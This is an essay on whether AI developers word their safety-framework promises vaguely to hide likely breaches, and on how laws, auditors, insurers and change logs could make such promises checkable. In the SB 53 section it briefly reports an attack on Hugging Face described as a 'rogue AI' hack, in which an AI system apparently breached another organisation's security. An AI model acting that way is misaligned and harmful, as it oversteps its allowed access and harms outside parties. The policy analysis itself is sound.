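Leaders who had to name a single value lied more than 70% of the time when the true value was middling, usually by calling it high. Leaders who were free to be vague lied much less, and many instead sent a blank message or said that the value was "intermediate or high". When the value was high, most leaders said so. A careful follower could therefore have worked out that a vague message usually meant a middling value, but followers didn't seem to notice and contributed about as often as before.

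If developers behave like these leaders, their vague promises contain information that most of the audience misses. A developer required to give a figure might also give a false one. This is less likely than in the experiment, where nobody punished liars, because a journalist or a court may be able to prove the company's figure false.

### How much to infer about one developer

In the incentive model, honest and dishonest developers both prefer a weak check if the strong one makes mistakes. Suppose that 90% of developers that plan to break a promise choose uncheckable wording, and that 60% of those that plan to keep it do the same. An outsider who initially thought the two kinds of developer were equally common should be 60% confident that a developer that makes an uncheckable promise plans to break it. That is a reason to look more closely, but it is far too little evidence for an accusation.

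Outsiders learn nothing about an individual developer from vague wording that every developer uses. All twelve developers with frameworks did badly at defining how much risk they would tolerate, so an outsider can't learn much from one company's vagueness on that point. Differences between companies are more informative. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic 75% for describing an executive with responsibility for risk, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% for mentioning a related role. A developer that leaves out such a description can't easily argue that nobody knows how to write one.

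### Innocent explanations and what they predict

If developers use vague wording strategically, we would expect them to be exact about promises that are easy to keep and vague about those they expect to break. We would also expect them to soften a promise when a new model is about to make it hard to keep. xAI's decision to drop its numerical limit on lying, ten months after releasing a model that exceeded it, is consistent with this, but xAI may also have decided that the test suited some models badly. OpenAI, by contrast, applied its existing cybersecurity rule to Astra rather than softening it.

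**Immature measurement** is the most common innocent explanation. It predicts that developers will be vague about things nobody can measure well, exact about things that are easy to specify, and more exact as tests improve. The best existing practices do score much higher on governance than on risk analysis, as this explanation predicts. But the median developer scored almost equally badly on both, and poor measurement can't explain why developers left out so much about who makes decisions.

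The same assessment suggests, more charitably, that frameworks work better for improving a company's own risk management than for helping outsiders hold it to account. Staff who use a document to organise unfinished work may see no need to define every term. Karnofsky defends Anthropic's rewrite partly on these grounds.

Security gives developers a reason to hide how they protect model weights and their most dangerous test results. A developer whose only concern is security should still be willing to show these details to a trusted inspector in confidence, as Anthropic has done to some extent with METR. It should also be precise about matters that pose no security risk. Security doesn't explain why the White House accord's signatories would only "aim" to hold a board meeting, since knowing the date wouldn't help a thief.

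Lawyers may also soften promises because they fear liability. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, so even a careful company has a reason to write "may" where it fully expects to act. If fear of liability were the main cause, promises should have weakened faster once the law took effect in January 2026. Zhu found that weakenings made up 78% of altered commitments in revisions before that date and 72% afterwards. These figures provide no evidence that the law led companies to weaken their promises, but there were few revisions, and companies could have softened their wording between the law's enactment in 2025 and the date it took effect.

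A company may word a promise vaguely because it fears lawsuits or because it wants to hide a breach. These motives are especially hard to tell apart, since in both cases the company wants to avoid a penalty. But a company that fears lawsuits will often go on to do what the promise suggests, while one that is hiding a breach will not.

### Oversight or decoupling

Large organisations can also mislead outsiders without anyone noticing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" in explaining why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. When an organisation divides work among specialists, nobody may see how their separate departures from the rules add up. In an AI company, lawyers, security staff and researchers might each change a few clauses of a framework, and the person who writes the change log might know about only some of the changes.

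This would leave gaps in the log, but the gaps should affect stronger and weaker promises about equally. Decoupling predicts a different pattern. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, and later Nils Brunsson, described organisations that display rules to satisfy outsiders but work differently in practice. Such an organisation would advertise the rules it adds and say less about the ones it loosens.

Zhu's results fit decoupling better on this point, because developers' accounts failed to identify weakenings more often than strengthenings. The accounts also failed to identify 74% of the commitments that developers removed outright, compared with 62% of those they added. If every change were independent, the overall difference between weakenings and strengthenings would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But one person may describe dozens of changes in the same log, so the true chance is probably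 higher. In Anthropic's first major revision, however, strengthenings were harder to identify than weakenings.

Accidental omission probably explains part of the pattern too. Zhu thinks that people who summarise a revision by theme would tend to write partial announcements, which name the general area of a change but not its direction.

None of this proves intent. Zhu suggests that people who write change logs may simply champion the new measures they worked on. A new kind of report has a name and is easier to announce than a change from "will" to "may", which is easy to leave out. This helps explain why additions are more visible than removals. It explains the gap between weakenings and strengthenings less well, because a change from "may" to "will" is just as easy to omit.

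The argument for decoupling also has a gap. Decoupling concerns conduct, but Zhu compared the rules with the company's descriptions of them. When Anthropic dropped its promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, its staff may have kept the list anyway. To show decoupling in the full sense, a researcher would need evidence of what developers did, such as the accounts of how little computing power OpenAI's superalignment team received.

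### What climate promises make it possible to test

A researcher would ideally compare hundreds of promises with their results to learn whether companies choose weak promises because they expect to fail. But only about a dozen AI developers have safety frameworks, and most of the results are private. Corporate climate promises are more suitable for this comparison, because many companies make them and report progress in a common unit, tonnes of greenhouse gas.

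The issuer of a sustainability-linked bond usually pays more interest if it fails to meet a stated environmental target by a stated date. Suppose a company borrows €500 million for eight years and agrees to pay an extra 0.25 percentage points, or €1.25 million a year, if it misses. A miss costs €6.25 million if the target is tested after three years but only €1.25 million if it is tested after seven, so a company that expects to miss would prefer the later date.

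A researcher could test whether companies that chose late dates missed their targets more often than similar companies that chose early ones. The comparison would have to be within an industry, since an electricity company might choose a late date because it needs seven years to replace its power stations, rather than to avoid the penalty. If late dates mainly reflected slow construction, companies that chose them should miss no more often than companies with similar projects that chose early dates.

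Emissions targets offer a similar test. A company can promise to cut its total emissions or its emissions per unit of output. If it cuts emissions per unit by 30% while output grows by 50%, its total emissions rise by 5% (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05), but it still keeps a promise to cut emissions per unit. Companies that already plan to expand gain most from a per-unit target, so a researcher could compare the type of target each company chose with its investment plans at the time. A company with no intent to mislead might also choose a per-unit target because it can't predict demand.

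Even a clear result would apply only partly to AI, because climate targets involve much less security secrecy and bond investors can demand a contract. But if companies often chose weak targets when they expected to miss, even with good measurements and little information to protect from theft, it would be harder to believe that AI developers never do the same.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

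For AI developers, the most useful evidence would show what a company knew when it chose the words.

| Evidence | Expected if the developer is hiding a likely breach | Expected if the reason is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and internal emails | Staff removed a figure because they expected to miss it | Staff removed it because the test was unreliable or the detail would help an attacker |
| Timing of a revision | The wording softens after poor internal results | The wording changes after new research or legal advice, whatever the results |
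| Arrival of a better test | The promise stays vague | The promise becomes more exact |
| Offer of an accurate, confidential check | The developer refuses | The developer accepts, unless it fears that a court could obtain the findings |
| Later conduct | The developer breaks vague promises more often than exact ones that cost about as much to keep | The developer keeps both kinds about equally often |

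The timing of a change to a promise can mislead on its own, because a poor result can also reveal that the promise was badly designed. Anthropic, for example, lengthened its testing deadlines after finding that frequent tests crowded out thorough ones. An internal record from before the result would help explain the change, especially if it showed that staff already thought the rule was mistaken.

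Refusing a check would be stronger evidence of dishonesty than vague wording. Suppose an outsider is 60% confident that a developer plans to break its promise, and the developer then refuses an accurate, confidential check. If 80% of dishonest developers would refuse and only 20% of honest ones, the outsider's confidence should rise to about 86%. But if fear of lawsuits would lead half of honest developers to refuse, it should rise only to about 71%.

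A developer may have several reasons at once for making a promise vague. An engineer might want to remove a number because the test is poor, a lawyer because it creates liability, and an executive because the next model will exceed it. The published text would look the same in each case, so the drafts are the best evidence of the reasons. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might reveal some drafts, because a court can order the company to hand over internal records.

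## How outsiders can obtain promises they can check

A lawsuit can reveal why a company chose its words, but usually only after something has gone wrong. A promise that outsiders can check from the start is more useful, and most of the methods for writing one are several years old. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors, describes how developers could make verifiable claims, which are precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. It recommends outside audits, rewards for finding flaws, shared records of accidents, better logs and detailed measurement of the computing power a project uses. OpenAI could have used such measurements to show how much of its computing power its superalignment team received.

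### Three promises rewritten

Developers typically promise to apply appropriate safeguards to dangerous models, involve outside experts in testing, and protect their model weights. The table lists the five parts of a breach condition for each promise and separates public from confidential evidence. Its numbers are examples.

| | Adequate safeguards | External testing | Model security |
|---|---|---|---|
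| Act | Hold back the model until outside attackers have spent 300 hours on it without getting detailed help with a biological weapon | Give two outside evaluators the model for 30 days, including a version without filters | Have an outside firm try to steal the weights, starting from an ordinary employee's account, and fix what it finds |
| Trigger | The model scores above a published mark on a named biology test | A release under a new name, or an update that raises the score on a named test by five points | The calendar |
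| Deadline | Before release | Before release, with a statement from the evaluators within 14 days after it | Once a year, with serious weaknesses fixed within 90 days |
| Public evidence | Model version, hours spent, number of successes | Evaluators' names, dates, access, and whether redactions changed their conclusions | The firm's name, the date, the standard and the final result |
| Confidential evidence | The prompts and the model's answers | The full report | The list of weaknesses |
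| Who decides | The attackers, under scoring rules fixed beforehand | The evaluators | The testing firm |

The 300 hours come from a calculation. If successful attacks on a model arrive at random, once every 100 hours on average, the chance that 300 hours pass without one is e⁻³, or about 5%. A model that weak would fail the test about 95% of the time. The assumption of a constant average rate is crude, because attackers learn as they go, but the calculation gives a reason for choosing 300 hours over 30.

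A much stronger model, which attackers could break only once every 1,000 hours on average, would still fail about 26% of the time. If failure counted as a breach, few honest developers would accept the test. But under this wording, a developer breaks its promise only by releasing a model that hasn't passed, so a developer whose model fails through bad luck just has to make some repairs and test again. The attackers should publish their successes as well as their failures, because a model they can break every 100 hours on average has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

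A promise to test models needs a trigger that outsiders can check. If Google had promised new evaluations whenever a model's score on a named test changed by at least five points, anyone with access to its updated reasoning mode could have run that test to find out whether the update needed them.

The security promise should refer to a standard that the developer didn't write. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. The testing firm can certify that a company passed the third level in March without giving thieves much help. Revealing a failure would help them, so the firm should publish its result only after the 90 days for repairs.

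In all three cases, the reviewers should not depend on the developer for their next contract, for the reasons the Gujarat experiment showed.

### Evidence that does not expose secrets

A developer can keep a document private and still prove later that it hasn't changed. It runs the file through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. If someone later changes a word, the file will produce a different string. A developer could publish the hash of its test plan before testing begins and show the plan to an auditor afterwards. The auditor could then confirm that nobody had lowered the pass mark after seeing the results. The same method would show whether the company released the same model that evaluators tested. But a matching hash doesn't show that the file was right in the first place.

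Most confidential evidence will still need a trusted reader. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an outside party assess whether a company is following its own framework, in a review that could range from minimal to comprehensive. Such a reviewer could have ruled independently in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where the outside evaluators had examined the model but not OpenAI's compliance.

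The word "audit" is vague, since it might mean a week with a company's documents or a year with its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) addresses this with four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A developer that promised an audit at a stated level would find it harder to pass off a brief review as a thorough one.

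### What California's law has achieved

Few developers will volunteer terms this exact, so getting them depends largely on who can demand them. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must publish and comply with a framework that covers ten topics, including its danger thresholds, use of outside evaluators, security and the risks of using models internally.

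With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for internal use of its models, normally every three months. Those summaries are confidential, so the state may be able to detect a breach that the public can't.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the developer's compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption covers only statements, so as the law is worded, a developer that fails to follow its framework can face a penalty even if it sincerely believed it was complying. This gives companies a reason to remove ambiguity before a dispute starts.

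A developer can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years. These requirements make it harder for a developer to hide a breach by keeping poor records, at least for the documents they cover.

Whistleblowers get uneven protection. The new rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If such an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations. But neither set of rules was written for people who talk to reporters, as Kahn's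 sources did about OpenAI's computing power.

Legislators softened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption, dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules and made risk assessments of internal use confidential, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports critics' complaints that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible for protection. Excluding contractors matters because developers often hire outsiders to attack their models.

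The lack of routine checks is a larger weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to check whether they comply. The state has to rely on press reports, employee tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap in SB 53, California's AI safety law. Most of the incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused none of these. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, so the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*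 (Pho, 2026), state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls the omission a mistake.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models that are still in training or evaluation. It proposed requiring developers to watch only for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI may sincerely want better rules, but it also gains if its rivals have to do the monitoring that it now has to do.

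California has begun to use its powers. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records a formal investigation that began in August and a subpoena to OpenAI in late September. The lawsuit followed in November. As of early December, no court is known to have imposed a penalty under SB 53. Alabama has no comparable law, but the Alabama Attorney General (2026) also subpoenaed OpenAI in August, so states can demand some of a developer's records under their ordinary powers.

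California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a binding agreement with OpenAI in 2025, when he cleared the company's restructuring, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Because OpenAI needed his approval, Bonta had much more bargaining power than a member of the public reading a framework.

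### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which is closer to California's law than the original was. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office could define a vague term without waiting for a new law.

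Illinois went further on verification by becoming the first American state to require independent audits of large developers' compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the annual audits start in January 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But developers still hire the auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did.

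In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditing. One sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law, and the other creates a registry of auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. The registry could address Desai's complaint that the White House accord never defines an independent auditor.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the Code of Practice gives them a way to show they are complying. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed.

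Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models, order corrective measures and fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. If the office had a 5% chance of catching a breach, the expected fine would be up to €30 million, compared with $50,000 under California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

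| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who checks compliance | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The attorney general, without routine audits | Investigation of OpenAI and a lawsuit; no known penalty under SB 53 |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A new state office that can write rules | None yet |
| Illinois | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors whom developers hire | None yet |
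| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | The AI Office | Formal requests for information; no known fine |

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the recent incidents at AI companies the first real test of the rules. The office prefers to begin with private discussions about compliance, which may fix problems quickly, but the public won't learn much from them.

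Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company under scrutiny for a serious risk can offer voluntary commitments, which the European Commission can then make legally binding. If the company offered only "adequate safeguards", the Commission could ask for a test, a date and an outside assessor before closing the matter.

### Customers, insurers and investors

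Large customers can ask for terms that the public can't. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Losing one would cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine. A customer can also include a right of inspection in its contract and sue if the developer refuses.

Buyers have so far been better at getting documents from AI developers than at getting tests of their safety promises. In December 2025 the White House's budget office told federal agencies that buy language models to get basic documentation from the sellers, such as summaries of how a model works and its rules for acceptable use. The aim was to make the models truthful and politically neutral, not to prevent catastrophes. Buyers' interests can also differ from the public's, because buyers mostly care about the risks of their own use and some would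 prefer that a developer had fewer safeguards.

Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing accidents. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it covered because each explosion cost it money. An AI insurer could likewise inspect the developers it covers. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of facing a $500 million claim, for an expected cost of $10 million a year. If verified safeguards halved that chance, the insurer could cut the annual premium by about $5 million, enough to pay for many tests.

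But an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million has no financial reason to distinguish a $500 million accident from a $50 billion one. Insurers can also refuse to cover a developer, which then has no insurer asking to inspect it. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

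Investors can sue over misleading statements, and regulators can act on their behalf. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. The same principle could apply to a publicly traded developer that told shareholders it had tested every model when it hadn't. Vague promises are much harder to challenge because a court may treat them as ordinary corporate optimism.

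Shareholders can also vote for better disclosure. In 2024 a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI won about 37% of the vote, but the result didn't bind the company. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so the other shareholders couldn't pass a proposal without him. Lenders may have more influence over a developer that needs to borrow for data centres. They could model their loans on sustainability-linked bonds and charge more interest if the developer failed an outside security test.

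### An industry standards body

Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body in September 2026 that would test advanced models before release. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who proposed an American body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The proposed body was still under discussion in early December.

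FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. It can fine brokers or expel them from the industry. It works because most brokers have to belong to it and because the SEC supervises it. If membership of an AI body were voluntary and no government agency supervised it, a developer that disliked a verdict could leave.

A body shared by AI developers could make their promises easier to check. It could publish a single biology test, scoring rule and definition of independence for all members, so that "tested before release" meant the same thing at each company. It could also assign the evaluators. Developers now decide these things themselves, which lets them help define what counts as breaking their own promises. The risk is that members would set a standard they could all already meet.

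Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants measurement standards, a way to tell the right people about failed checks, a duty to fix the problems and clear responsibilities. She warned that without these, evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise".

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives, would require developers by law to embed outside evaluators in their development work. OpenAI supports it. If the act passed and also protected evaluators from dismissal, a developer could no longer end an evaluator's access because it disliked the findings.

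### A duty to list every changed commitment

A precise promise is of limited use if the developer can quietly replace it. California requires a justification for each material change to a framework. The EU Code requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year, publish or supply a log of how and why each one changed, and send updates to the AI Office within five business days. Zhu argues that both rules require the wrong thing, because a company can explain a revision at length without identifying every promise it altered.

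He proposes that developers list each material change separately and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker. Microsoft described one change only as aligning its "update cadence" with its legal duties. Under this rule, it would have had to write something like "Review of the framework: from every six months to every twelve months; weaker."

Zhu's data give the idea some support. When a company listed more separate items in its account of a revision, it tended to leave a smaller share of the changes unidentified (rank correlation −0.58). The length of the account mattered less (−0.24). With only eight revisions, these correlations are very imprecise, but a list with far fewer items than there were changes is likely to miss some of them. Microsoft listed six items for 21 material changes, and OpenAI listed twelve for 42.

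Meeting this duty would take little work. The earlier versions that Zhu studied contained between 17 and 73 commitments each, and he compared twelve pairs of versions himself with help from an AI model. A company that has just rewritten its own framework should find the job easier.

A redline would satisfy the duty almost automatically, but it gives a spelling correction and a dropped safeguard the same prominence. In the redline that Zhu checked in full, two of the five material changes also had no clear direction. A developer could technically comply by publishing hundreds of marked edits and leaving readers to find the important ones. A short list of the material changes, with the old wording beside the new, followed by the full redline, would be better.

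Developers should also have to keep old versions available. The log in Anthropic's separate compliance framework describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the texts of the first three, so outsiders can't check the log against them. The AI Office already receives every update from the Code's signatories and could compile the lists itself if the companies didn't.

### Would developers simply promise less?

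The main objection to stricter enforcement is that it could lead companies to make smaller promises. *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, raised a similar problem for treaties, arguing that states may keep them mainly because they require little. The paper was a reply to other scholars who had observed that states usually keep their treaties without much threat of punishment, and some of whom had concluded that punishment matters little.

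The depth of a treaty is how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Suppose a country's pollution is going to fall by 8% because old factories are closing. If the country signs a treaty to cut pollution by 5%, it will comply fully, but the treaty will have achieved nothing. A treaty that required a 30% cut would give the country much more to gain by cheating, so it would need a stronger punishment to deter cheating.

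The same problem arises with safety promises. Suppose a developer can make an ambitious promise, which earns 10 in reputation and costs 12 to keep, or a modest one, which earns 7 and costs 2. It loses 20 if outsiders catch it breaking either. With a 20% chance of detection, the developer does best by making the ambitious promise and breaking it, which nets 6 on average, while keeping the modest promise nets 5. If the chance of detection rises to 80%, breaking the ambitious promise nets −6 on average and keeping it nets −2, so the developer does best by making the modest promise and keeping it, which still nets 5.

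Stricter checks have made the promise smaller, but the developer now does something where before it did nothing, so a smaller promise isn't always a loss for safety. The objection to smaller promises is much stronger if a company's staff work hard towards an ambitious goal even when they expect to miss it. Karnofsky believes public goals drove much of Anthropic's work on preventing jailbreaks, and a lawyer who feared a penalty might have removed those goals from the framework.

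There is little direct evidence of this effect among AI developers, and it doesn't appear in the few revisions that Zhu could compare from before and after SB 53 took effect. xAI replaced its numerical limit on lying with a judgement about "acceptable" risk. Downs and his co-authors would predict this kind of change, but we can't tell from one case whether fear of the law caused it.

The usual proposal is to make some content compulsory, so that a developer can't escape enforcement by promising nothing. SB 53 does this weakly, because it only lists topics that a framework must cover. A developer must describe how it sets its danger thresholds, but the law doesn't specify where those thresholds should be or how exact they must be.

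The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. Each signatory's framework must describe who has which responsibility, so a missing name is easy to spot. This requirement fills a gap, since the median developer in Stelling and colleagues' assessment scored zero for having an executive risk officer.

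### Testing the case for a legal minimum

Someone has to set the minimum, and every option has a drawback. Legislators have the most authority but can weaken a bill under pressure, as California's did. An industry body has more technical knowledge but would be regulating its own members. A specialist agency, such as New York's new office or the EU's AI Office, seems the best compromise, provided it can hire enough experts.

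The EU unit responsible for evaluating models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Experts are also scarce and move between employers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, lists contributors who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports. Such people understand the industry well, but they may end up regulating a former employer or joining a company they regulated.

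CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among states and other governments that developers should publish safety frameworks, but notes that the US federal government has opposed state regulation of advanced AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a weak federal standard could lower the minimum in every state at once.

Keeping the minimum up to date is harder still. *Trust but Verify* warns that acting early may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 deals with this by letting companies design their own practices while the state gathers evidence. But about seven months after taking effect, the law failed to cover the most important incident so far. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, but these will take effect only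 if legislators adopt them.

It would be better to put the lasting requirements in the law and the details in rules that an agency can revise quickly. The law could require each framework to name an act, a trigger, a deadline, the available evidence and an outside judge, because these requirements would make as much sense in ten years as they do now. The agency could then decide each year how many hours testers should spend attacking a model, or which biology test to use.

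Compliance in form only is the hardest of these problems to prevent. A developer could name a person for each of the EU's four responsibilities and then ignore everyone it named. The Code also requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture", which an official can hardly verify from documents. A detailed checklist would catch companies that do nothing, but it could encourage others to do only what it lists.

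Regulators can reduce this risk by sometimes checking the results themselves. The AI Office can obtain access to a model, so it could repeat a random sample of the tests a developer reports, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' measurements. It could also ask the people named in a framework when they last objected to a release and what happened next, which a company that had only filled in the form would struggle to answer.

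### Which promises should stay flexible

Some promises would be worse if they were exact. Testing methods improve quickly, and a company bound to the methods of 2024 would miss abilities that newer methods reveal. Security staff need to change their defences without telling attackers, and research teams need to drop projects that aren't working. Nobody yet knows how to state an exact limit on the chance that a model has dangerous goals, so any number in a promise about it would give readers false confidence.

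Anthropic's old three-month testing deadline displaced more thorough work, so regulators should hesitate to set a schedule unless they can also judge the quality of the work.

Promises about publication dates, the choice of judge, notice of changes and reports of serious incidents need much less flexibility. Outsiders can check them easily, and they don't depend on unsettled science. For instance, a developer can't justify discretion over whether to report a break-in by arguing that nobody knows how to measure one.

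A developer that needs discretion can promise to record how it uses that discretion. For example, it might reserve the right to replace a planned test with a better one, provided it writes down the reason before it sees any results, gives the record to its auditor the same day and publishes the substitution within 30 days. Its scientists could then use the test they thought best, and an outsider who found an unannounced substitution would have clear proof of a breach.
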